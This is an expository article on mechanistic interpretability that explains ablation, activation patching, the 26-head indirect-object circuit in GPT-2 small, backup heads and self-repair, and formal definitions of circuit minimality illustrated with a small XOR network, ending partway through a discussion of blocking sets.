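# Localising a mechanism to a few components: what can be claimed short of a full circuit, and why minimality is hard to show

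## What a localisation claims and what a circuit claims

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. In many papers, they pick a behaviour of a language model, interfere with parts of the model one at a time, and report that a handful of those parts matter. This kind of finding is called a localisation. A circuit is a more ambitious finding that describes which parts carry out the behaviour from input to output and how those parts are connected. Researchers support both with much the same experiments and often describe them in the same words.

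### The model as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at a single position. Both read from the residual stream and add their output back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and twelve MLPs.

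Because every part adds to the same residual stream, a head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 2 wrote, even with other layers between them. Many researchers therefore draw the model as a graph in which edges also join parts in non-adjacent layers, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains. A component is any piece of this graph on which one can intervene: a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or an edge between two of these. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour.

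### A task is a set of prompts and a score

To make a behaviour precise enough to measure, this literature defines a task as a prompt distribution, which is a rule for generating prompts, together with a score. Without further evidence, a result holds only for that pair. Wang and colleagues, for example, studied indirect object identification, the ability to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Their main score was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

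The logit difference has become the usual choice for good reasons, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains. A component that promotes names in general raises both logits without changing their difference, so the score isolates the choice between Mary and John. The difference is also roughly linear in the residual stream, so the components' contributions roughly add up. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. The logit difference also rises when an intervention merely lowers the wrong answer's logit, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the separate logits as well.

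### Ablation and patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output with an uninformative value and running the rest of the model as usual. The simplest value is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant offset. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This keeps whatever is constant across those prompts and removes the rest, so the choice of prompts determines what information is lost. Each of their reference sentences had three unrelated names. An average over the task's own sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs to solve the task.

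Resample ablation replaces the component's value with its value from a run on one other prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports the argument that replacing the value with zero or a mean takes the model too far from activations that could actually occur. Rai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a component whose outputs all lie on a circle. The mean of those outputs is the centre, where no real output falls.

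Activation patching means copying an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Copying activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run tests which of the replaced activations were necessary for the answer "Rome". They call this noising, and it is also known as resample ablation. Denoising copies activations from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run to test which are sufficient to restore "Rome".

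Noising and denoising can give different lists of components. If the output requires both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour but restoring only one has no effect, so only noising finds them. If either A or B is enough, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, so only denoising finds them.

A stricter test of sufficiency keeps the chosen components and ablates everything else. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, ran this test by setting every component outside the hypothesised circuit to zero. It is stricter than restoring an activation because a restored activation already contains the results of everything computed upstream. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a tiny circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which a head copies "Nobel" forward and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron's activation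 is enough to restore the answer, but keeping the neuron and ablating the head removes it, because the circuit needs both.

### One head, three numbers

Suppose a model's average logit difference on a task is 3.0. Mean-ablating one attention head lowers it to 0.6. Keeping that head and mean-ablating all the other heads gives 0.9.

Replacing the head's output with the reference average lowers the model's score from 3.0 to 0.6. This supports a claim of necessity, because the behaviour depends heavily on the head on these prompts and against this average. The drop does not show that the head performs four fifths of the computation, because the head may only pass on what earlier heads computed, or later heads may need its output before they can do anything. Showing that the head is specific to this task would take separate experiments.

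The score of 0.9 counts against sufficiency, since the head alone reaches only 30% of the full score. Interpreting that 30% also requires the score with every head ablated. If that score is zero, the head contributes something by itself, but if it is 0.8, the head alone contributes almost nothing. The 80% lost and the 30% kept can add up to 110% because the heads interact.

Ablation can understate a head's contribution if other heads compensate for its loss. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that take over the work of certain other heads only when those are ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such compensation made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, ablating a head that contributes 2.4 would lower the score by only 0.72, leaving it at 2.28 instead of 0.6. A researcher with a high threshold might then miss the most important head in the model.

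### From an effect to a minimal circuit

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) puts localisations and circuits in one class of claim because both are tested by intervening on the network and measuring an effect. It treats separately claims that a distinct, higher-level model explains the network. This grouping makes sense for the statistics of evaluation, but the claims within the class differ considerably in strength.

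| Claim | What a researcher has to show |
|---|---|
| These components have an effect | Intervening on them changes the score on stated prompts |
| They are necessary | Ablating them, and nothing else, degrades the behaviour |
| They are sufficient | Ablating everything else leaves the behaviour intact |
| They form a complete circuit | The set includes every component the model uses for the task, backups among them |
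| The circuit is minimal | The set contains nothing superfluous |

A component can affect a behaviour without being necessary for it. Wang and colleagues found heads that push against the right answer, so removing them raises the score.

A necessary component need not be sufficient, as the invented head shows. Wang and colleagues also found a real example in GPT-2 small, which stayed good at the task when they knocked out any single MLP layer except the first. That makes the first MLP layer necessary, but it hardly shows that the layer can tell an indirect object from a subject by itself. Nor does sufficiency imply necessity, since another component may be able to replace a sufficient one. Ranking sufficiency above necessity is therefore partly a convention, justified because the keep-only test checks all the rest of the model at once.

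Researchers disagree about how much an ablation shows, even about necessity. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, hold that necessity is a counterfactual claim about a particular input (without this component, the output would have been different) and that an average effect over many prompts does not establish it. Heimersheim and Nanda say that noising tests necessity. Most experiments can show necessity only in the averaged sense, which seems defensible as long as the paper states which prompts and which ablation it used.

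A sufficient set of components can still be incomplete. It may omit backup heads, which are inactive while the main heads work, or heads that lower the model's score. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit with half the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can match the full model's score. A complete circuit need not be minimal, since the entire network is a complete circuit for everything it does.

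### Faithfulness, completeness, minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, and most later papers use the same terms. A circuit is faithful if, on its own, it performs the task about as well as the whole model. It is complete if it contains every component the model uses for the task. It is minimal if it contains no component irrelevant to the task. Wang and colleagues gave formulas for completeness and minimality, and later work has distinguished four inequivalent senses of "minimal".

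A single percentage makes faithfulness, the most familiar of the three criteria, look more solid than it is. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices behind any such figure, including the substitute value, the token positions, and whether to ablate nodes or edges. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same combination of choices. The criteria can also conflict, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, note that a circuit cannot always satisfy all three. For example, completeness requires including backup heads, but they contribute little in normal running, so a simple search for idle parts would remove them.

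Minimality is harder to show than surveys sometimes suggest. Rai and colleagues describe the usual test as ablating random components of the circuit and measuring the change in behaviour, and they take a large change as a sign that all parts are necessary. But a large change can occur even when most parts are unnecessary. Suppose a circuit has ten heads, and the behaviour needs two of them while the other eight do nothing. Ablating five heads at random will remove at least one of the two working heads 78% of the time, and the behaviour will collapse even though the circuit includes eight unnecessary heads.

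Ablating each head separately is a better test, but a change in the output each time still doesn't show that the set is minimal. If one head adds 1.0 to the score and another subtracts 1.0, removing either one changes the score, but removing both leaves it unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge that researchers in much of the field typically claim only to have found a set that suffices, not the smallest one.

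### Why short papers stop early

Testing the 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time takes 144 ablations, each repeated over the prompts. But completeness and minimality concern combinations of components, and a circuit of only 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which tests single components on narrowly varied prompts, from confirmatory patching, which ablates everything outside the proposed circuit on prompts that vary every feature in the hypothesis. A four-page paper usually has room for the exploratory part and perhaps one confirmatory check. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires more for strong evidence of a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples.

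A study can stop at localisation without tracing a full circuit, as long as it claims only localisation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports that 24 of 476 components in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, recover 91% of the effect that a cue in the prompt has on the model's decision. That is 2.85 times what random components of the same kind and layer recover, which implies a random baseline of about 32% that the 91% alone does not show. The same method, applied to the model's explanation of its decision, also picked out a few high-scoring components, at 2.42 times random. But this result failed a check whose thresholds the study had fixed in advance, with an effect of 0.57 standard deviations where the check required 2. The method can therefore pick out a few high-scoring components even when they carry nothing specific to the task.

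Readers treat a localisation as a full circuit partly because a list of heads looks like a complete list of the mechanism's parts. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) list three assumptions needed to read a patching result as the mechanism: the chosen components account for every causal pathway, patching activates no dormant parallel circuit, and the score captures the property of interest. The first assumption is completeness, which a localisation has not tested.

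The wording of papers encourages readers to treat a localisation as a circuit. Joshi and colleagues had language models compare 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports, typically through a definite article ("the circuit") or a verb such as "performs" or "encodes". This figure is uncertain. It falls to 47% if purely conventional phrases are not counted as overstatement, the models agreed with each other only moderately, and a hedge such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's rating. Circuit-discovery papers had the highest rate of any type, 64% on average. The rate was similar in abstracts (53.3%) and everywhere else (52.9%), so lack of space does not seem to be the cause.

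## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small: the first minimality test

In 2022 Wang and colleagues went well beyond localisation by proposing a circuit of 26 attention heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and describing what each group of heads does. They also tested whether any of the 26 was unnecessary. All 26 passed, but the test was weaker than the word "minimal" suggests.

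### Tracing the circuit back from the output

To solve the task, a model can find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. In the sentence about Mary and John, the subject, John, occurs twice, which leaves the indirect object, Mary. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this, and they looked for the heads that carry out each step.

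They started at the output and worked backwards with a technique they called path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output and lets every later component react. It therefore can't separate a head that writes the answer itself from a head that only supplies information to others. Path patching measures the effect of one head (the sender) on one chosen destination (the receiver) and blocks the routes that pass through other heads:

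1. Run the model on an original prompt and on a second prompt with three unrelated names in place of the original ones, and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, but take the sender's output from the second prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, let the MLPs recompute, and record what the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded value, and let everything after it compute as usual.

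The fall in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts, measures how much the path from sender to receiver matters.

Only a few heads had large effects when the receiver was the model's final output. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer 9, head 6, and so on, counting from zero) lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three, which the researchers called name movers, attend mostly to the indirect object and seem to copy whatever name they attend to. To check this, the researchers passed each name through a head's weights as if the head attended only to that name. For the name movers, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

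Wang and colleagues next used path patching to find which heads affect the name movers' queries, which determine the positions the name movers attend to. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 strongly influenced these queries. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the subject, so the four must normally steer attention away from it. The paper calls them S-inhibition heads (S for subject). By patching in these heads' outputs from altered prompts, Wang and colleagues separated two signals, one for where the subject first appeared and one for which name it is. Position matters more, with a coefficient of 2.31 against 0.99 in a simple additive fit. Two more rounds of path patching identified the heads that detect the repeated name and the heads that some of those depend on.

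| Class | Heads | Role on these prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the subject to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the subject's second mention to its first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from the subject |
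| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy the name once the name movers are gone |

The circuit also specifies the token position at which each head acts, so it includes only 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position. The evidence is weaker for the heads closer to the input. For lack of time, Wang and colleagues left out some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads, and they did not investigate how the induction heads produce a position signal.

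### The backup heads

Since every class had several members, the researchers ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. They expected the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Repeating the path patching on the ablated model showed that other heads had taken over the copying. Even head 10.7, which normally lowers the logit difference, now raised it.

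Wang and colleagues called eight of these heads backup name movers. The number is partly a convention, because they kept heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, one prefers the subject's first mention, and one attends to the subject's second mention. Swapping some of them for others reportedly makes little difference to the circuit. In a workshop version from the same year, Wang and colleagues counted 28 heads in seven classes, so they drew the circuit's boundary differently in the two versions.

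### Three scores and two parallel circuits

The faithfulness, completeness and minimality criteria each have a formula. F(C) is the average logit difference when the heads in circuit C run normally and mean ablation replaces all the others. M is the full model, and C∖K is C without the components in K.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|, the incompleteness score, should be small for every subset K of C.
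- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there should be some set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The 26-head circuit scores 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it recovers 87% of the performance, though this figure depends on the ablation method.

Wang and colleagues explain the other two criteria with an imaginary model that contains two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂. Either chain can do the task, and the model combines their results with a logical OR. A circuit made up of only C₁ is perfectly faithful but incomplete. If K is all of C₁, removing K from both the circuit and the model leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still has C₂ and solves the task, so the incompleteness score is large.

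The two chains together pass the minimality test. If v is any component of C₁ and K is all of C₂, then removing K leaves C₁ to do the task alone, and removing v as well breaks the chain. The same argument works for C₂, so the union counts as minimal even though either chain would be enough. Minimal here means that every component matters under some ablation of the others, not that no smaller circuit can do the task.

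### Why the circuit has 26 heads and not 13

Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit from three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, two induction heads, two duplicate token heads and two previous token heads. These 13 heads come within 0.1 of the full model's score. Adding the other 13 heads of the main circuit widens that gap to 0.46. Two of the added heads make the right answer less likely, which probably explains part of the loss. On faithfulness alone, a researcher should prefer the naive circuit, which is also smaller.

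Completeness is the reason to prefer the 26-head circuit to the smaller, naive one. There were about 67 million subsets of heads to test removing, so the researchers sampled them. They tried ten random subsets, then each class of heads, and then a greedy search that added one head at a time to the removed set K to maximise the incompleteness score. On the random subsets and the classes, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model and the naive circuit fell far below it. One would expect this because the backup heads let the model still copy the name after the name movers are removed, while the naive circuit has lost all the heads it used for copying.

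The greedy search gave a much worse result, finding sets K for which the larger circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the 87% for faithfulness is a coincidence). The naive circuit did about equally badly. One of the sets found for the larger circuit contains an induction head, both previous token heads and a negative head. The researchers could not interpret such mixtures or tell from them what the circuit lacks. They concede that the larger circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests". It matches the model's response better than the naive circuit does under the kinds of damage they had thought of, but it had no clear advantage under damage chosen to expose a difference.

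### What the minimality scores show

Every head in the circuit reached a minimality score of at least 1% of the model's logit difference for some K. The scores vary widely, as these five heads show.

| Head v | Heads already ablated (K) | Score before ablating v | Score after | Minimality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, duplicate token | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 1.30 (37%) |
| 10.7, negative | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | 0.94 (26%) |
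| 9.9, name mover | none | 2.62 | 2.26 | 0.36 (10%) |
| 9.6, name mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 0.20 (6%) |
| 9.0, backup | all other name movers, backups and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 (1%) |

Wang and colleagues chose K separately for each head. They usually took the other members of the head's class, but some heads needed a more careful choice. The circuit contains 25 other heads, so there are about 34 million possible sets K for each head, and the head passes if any one of them succeeds. Some freedom in choosing K is necessary, because a backup head shows an effect only once the heads it backs up are removed. But the test becomes easier to pass as a researcher tries more sets, and the criterion does not correct for the number of attempts.

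The 1% threshold is also low. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 each qualified with a change of 0.04, measured in a circuit that had already lost almost all of its performance. The paper does not compare these scores with those of heads outside the circuit, so an irrelevant head might pass 1% too. Effects this small also warrant caution because the figures for the circuit with nothing ablated are inconsistent. The table behind these scores gives 2.62, whereas a faithfulness gap of 0.46 implies 3.10. Whatever the cause, the difference of 0.48 is twelve times the effect that qualified those two heads.

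The evidence for most of the other backups is better. With the three name movers ablated, the circuit still scores 2.11. Removing six of the backups one after another lowers the score to 0.81, with each removal lowering it by between 0.12 and 0.42.

Because the formula takes an absolute value, a head passes whether its removal hurts the circuit or helps it. That makes sense for the negative heads, which belong in any accurate account of what the model does, but it is odd for name mover 9.6. In the only setting reported as evidence that 9.6 is needed, removing it raised the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11, the opposite of what its role predicts. The minimality scores also don't rank the heads by importance. Name mover 9.9 has a quarter of the score of duplicate token head 0.1, partly because the backup heads were still present to compensate for its loss.

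The test also covers only attention heads. All twelve MLPs ran normally, so the circuit consists of 26 heads plus every MLP in the model. Separate experiments suggest that the MLPs are redundant too. The model can still do the task without any single one of the last eleven, but ablating all eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means the wrong name got the higher logit. Some of these MLPs must do something the task requires, but the minimality test doesn't show which ones.

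### Objections to the definitions

Niels and Iván, two participants in the 2023–24 winter cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, published a critique of all three metrics on LessWrong. Their main objection to minimality is that it tests components one at a time, so two components that cancel each other can both pass. In their example, a network adds up the outputs of node A, which does the task perfectly, and two nodes that always output −1 and +1. The three nodes together count as minimal, though A alone works just as well.

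The result of the minimality test also depends on how finely one divides the network. If the two constant nodes count as a single node, removing it changes nothing, so the circuit is no longer minimal. Splitting a useless part in two can therefore make a circuit pass the test.

Niels and Iván conclude that the score should apply to every subset of components, not just single ones. In their example, the pair of constant nodes would then fail, because no choice of K produces a change. A real backup would still pass, with K set to the head that it backs up. This test requires a search over pairs of subsets, which is infeasible for 26 heads. Wang and colleagues scored only single heads, so their result leaves open whether some group of heads could be removed without any loss.

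Another objection is that every unfaithful circuit also counts as incomplete, because the incompleteness score equals the faithfulness gap when K is empty. Strangely, this means that the circuit made of A and the +1 node is incomplete, and one can "complete" it by removing the +1 node.

Niels and Iván overstate the metric's limits when they add that it cannot show whether a circuit would improve with more components. It does show this in the example of two parallel chains and in one of their own examples, where a circuit fails because it lacks a backup that the model has. The metric does not show which component to add.

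They regard the requirement to include backups as a design choice with arguments on both sides. *Case Study*, a critical review on the website Mechanistic Validity, calls the circuit's minimality "complicated" because the name movers suffice and no single backup is necessary. Whether a backup belongs in the circuit depends largely on what it does when the model is intact, which researchers have learned more about since 2022.

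### What the backups do in an intact model

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages robustness. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation, usually called self-repair, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts. Often a later attention layer then contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. For ablations at middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

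Some of the repair in the indirect-object task happens without replacement heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the negative head 10.7 on ordinary web text. There it mainly lowers the score of a word that earlier layers predict and that has already occurred. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love". When the name movers are removed, the two negative heads have less to suppress, and this accounts for 39% of the repair. The backup heads work by a different mechanism.

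Another part of self-repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this, as a rough estimate. They ablated single heads in several models on general text and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution to it. They found self-repair in many late heads, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next.

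Rushing and Nanda also report that the backup name movers move names on more general text without any ablation. "Backup" therefore describes their behaviour on one narrow set of prompts. This fits a remark by Wang and colleagues that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and that redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers look at a small part of a model's behaviour.

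Circuit discovery only has to decide whether a component belongs. Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair will seldom change that decision except in borderline cases, because a few components matter far more than the rest. But they allow that repair may be complete on some narrow distributions, and the indirect-object prompts come close to that.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers a systematic way to find backup heads. Setting the outputs of the three name movers to zero lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. Ablating the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The paper proves that scoring heads one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant head. It therefore ablates each candidate twice, once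 with the name movers present and once without them, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows when the name movers are removed.

This ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an accuracy of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best ranking based on the intact model reached 0.665. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, the accuracy dropped to 0.40, so the ranking depends on removing the name movers specifically. Adding the top-ranked heads to an incomplete circuit cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

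This is similar to the 2022 minimality score, which also measures a head after others have been removed. The important improvement is that K is the same for every candidate, so nobody can pick a favourable set for each head. But the analyst must already know the primary heads, and the eight "correct" answers come from the list with the arbitrary 2% cut-off.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that the backups are dormant, arguing that self-repair releases an opposition that exists before any ablation. They vary the strength λ of an upstream component's signal from +1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer), rather than deleting the signal. Within that range, they find that a downstream part's contribution follows a straight line, own + γλ, with a fixed slope γ. If γ is negative, the part contributes more as the upstream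 signal fades. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach in the indirect-object circuit fit such a line, all with negative slopes. If a head switched on only after a loss, its contribution should instead stay flat and then rise.

Most of their evidence comes from a true-or-false task in four larger models, where 68 of 81 downstream parts responded reliably to the upstream signal. On that task, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the repair they audited, far less than the 30% in the earlier study. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the claim to have found a single mechanism behind self-repair seems premature.

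A straight-line response is consistent with what Gong and colleagues found. In the intact model, λ is 1 and the contribution is own + γ. If these two terms nearly cancel, ablating the head alone changes almost nothing, even though the head always responds to the name movers.

Repair can also occur when researchers delete nothing. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports it in Pythia-410M, a small open model, when heads stay active but coarse 4-bit rounding degrades their weights. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, ablating ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text caused 0.97 logits of repair. Changed contributions from other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51 of that.

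A complete circuit should include the backup heads if they respond continuously to the name movers, because they are then part of the model's ordinary computation. If they are inactive until the name movers are ablated, including them describes how the model responds to ablation. The 13-head circuit may be the better description for someone who only wants to know which heads produce the answer on these prompts.

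## A six-node network with four senses of minimal

To show that a circuit has no unnecessary parts, a researcher first has to define "unnecessary". Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) define four kinds of minimality in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* and illustrate them with a six-node network small enough to check by hand.

The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It combines its nodes with XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 when two values differ and 0 when they are equal. Any value XORed with itself therefore gives 0, and XORing with 0 changes nothing. The nodes are:

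- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The output is v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ v₄ ⊕ v₅ ⊕ v₆. It always equals x₂ because v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ adds nothing. Ablating a node means setting it to 0. A set of nodes is faithful if the network still outputs x₂ on all four inputs when every other node is ablated.

| Sense | What a faithful set must satisfy | Example | Sets that qualify |
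|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components makes it fail | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆} | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component makes it fail | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components, of whatever size, makes it fail | {v₂, v₄} | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful set has fewer components | {v₁} | 1 |

The whole network is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ changes the output to 0. It is not locally minimal, because removing v₆ has no effect. Hadad and colleagues use {v₁, …, v₅} as their quasi-minimal example, but that set is locally minimal too. Removing v₂ or v₃ changes its output to x₁ ⊕ x₂, removing v₄ or v₅ changes it to x₁, and removing v₁ changes it to 0.

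Removing any single node from the set {v₁, v₂, v₃} also makes it fail. Without v₁ it outputs 0, and without only v₂ or only v₃ it outputs x₁ ⊕ x₂. But the set is not subset-minimal, because v₁ still gives the right answer when both v₂ and v₃ are removed. Niels and Iván's two constant nodes cancel in the same way.

The set {v₂, v₄} outputs x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Neither node can do this alone, so the set is subset-minimal. But it is twice the size of {v₁}, the only cardinally minimal set. Removing nodes from {v₂, v₄} in every possible combination would not reveal this smaller circuit, because v₁ is not in the set.

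Of the network's 64 possible sets of nodes, 16 are faithful. All 16 are also quasi-minimal, so on this network quasi-minimality rules out none of the faithful sets. Showing that "removing any head from the circuit breaks it" establishes only local minimality, though many readers would take it as proof of minimality. The 2022 minimality score is an even weaker test, because it lets the researcher ablate other heads first.

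### Greedy pruning

The standard way to look for a small circuit is to start with the whole network and go through the components one at a time, permanently removing each one if the rest still passes the faithfulness test without it.

On the XOR network this takes six tests. Removing any one of v₁ to v₅ fails the test, so those five nodes stay and only v₆ is removed. Whatever the order of removal, the result is {v₁, …, v₅}, which has five times as many nodes as necessary. The procedure never removes v₂ and v₃ together, so it cannot detect that they cancel.

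The best-known method of this type is ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works through the edges of a transformer from the output back to the input and removes an edge if doing so has little effect on the model's output.

A single pass does not even guarantee local minimality. Suppose head A contributes 10 to a score, head P adds 2, heads Q and R each subtract 1, and a circuit passes if its score is within 1 of the full model's 10. Removing P first gives 8, so P stays. Removing Q gives 11, so Q goes. Removing R as well would give 12, so R stays, and so does A. But P can now be removed from the resulting circuit of A, P and R, because A and R together score 9, and R can be removed after that.

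Hadad and colleagues therefore also describe an exhaustive version, which repeats the pass until no single component can be removed, guaranteeing local minimality. At the other extreme, a binary search orders the components, removes the first half, and then removes more or fewer depending on whether the remaining circuit passes the test. It stops when the circuit passes without the first k components but fails if the next one is also removed. That next component is a breaking point, so the circuit is quasi-minimal.

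| Procedure | Guarantee | Tests for n components | Tests for 144 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Ends at a quasi-minimal circuit | About log₂ n | 8 |
| One greedy pass | Goes through a quasi-minimal circuit | n | 144 |
| Repeated greedy passes | Ends at a locally minimal circuit | At most about n²/2 | 10,440 |
| Trying every subset | Finds a cardinally minimal circuit | 2ⁿ | About 2 × 10⁴³ |

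A search with a weaker guarantee can still find a smaller circuit. Suppose a binary search removes the XOR nodes in the order v₆ to v₁. Its first test leaves {v₁, v₂, v₃} and passes, and its second leaves {v₁, v₂} and fails. It stops at three nodes after two tests, while the greedy search stops at five nodes after six tests. If the binary search removes the nodes in the opposite order, both tests fail and it returns the whole network.

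### Order of removal and monotonicity

The result of greedy pruning also depends on the order of removal when components can replace each other. For example, if head A can produce the answer alone and heads B and C can produce it together, removing A first leaves {B, C}, since both are then needed. Removing B first makes A necessary and allows C to be removed too, which leaves {A}.

Hadad and colleagues follow ACDC in working from later layers to earlier ones. Fixing the order makes a result repeatable, but nothing suggests that this order leads to the smallest circuit.

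Both {A} and {B, C} are subset-minimal, because the faithfulness test in this example is monotone, meaning that adding components to a faithful set never makes it fail. Hadad and colleagues prove that if the test is monotone, one greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the pass ended at a circuit with a smaller faithful circuit inside it. Some component c would then be in the larger circuit but not the smaller one. When the pass tested c, the other remaining components included the whole smaller circuit. By monotonicity, those components would have been faithful without c, so the pass would have removed c.

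The XOR test is not monotone, since {v₁} passes, {v₁, v₂} fails and {v₁, v₂, v₃} passes again. The test for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small is not monotone either. The naive 13-head circuit matches the model's score more closely than the published 26-head circuit does. With a tolerance of 0.3, the smaller circuit passes and the larger one that contains it fails. On such a task, greedy pruning is not guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit.

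Hadad and colleagues also show how to construct a monotone test. To pass, a circuit must stay close to the model for every input in some region, and for any values of the components outside the circuit that inputs from the same or a wider region could produce. When a component joins the circuit, it takes the value that the circuit computes for it. The test of the smaller circuit already included that value, so testing the larger circuit adds no new cases.

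The proof also assumes that any combination of activations from different inputs is a state that a single input could produce. This is a strong assumption for a trained network, where one input determines all the activations at once. Without it, the proof does not guarantee subset-minimality.

### Finding the smallest circuit through blocking sets

Even with a monotone test, greedy pruning can return {B, C} when {A} alone is enough. To find the smallest circuit without trying every subset, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal makes the behaviour fail no matter which other components remain.

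In the example with A, B and C, removing only one of them does not break the behaviour. Removing A and B breaks it, and so does removing A and C, but removing B and C does not. The blocking sets are therefore {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}.

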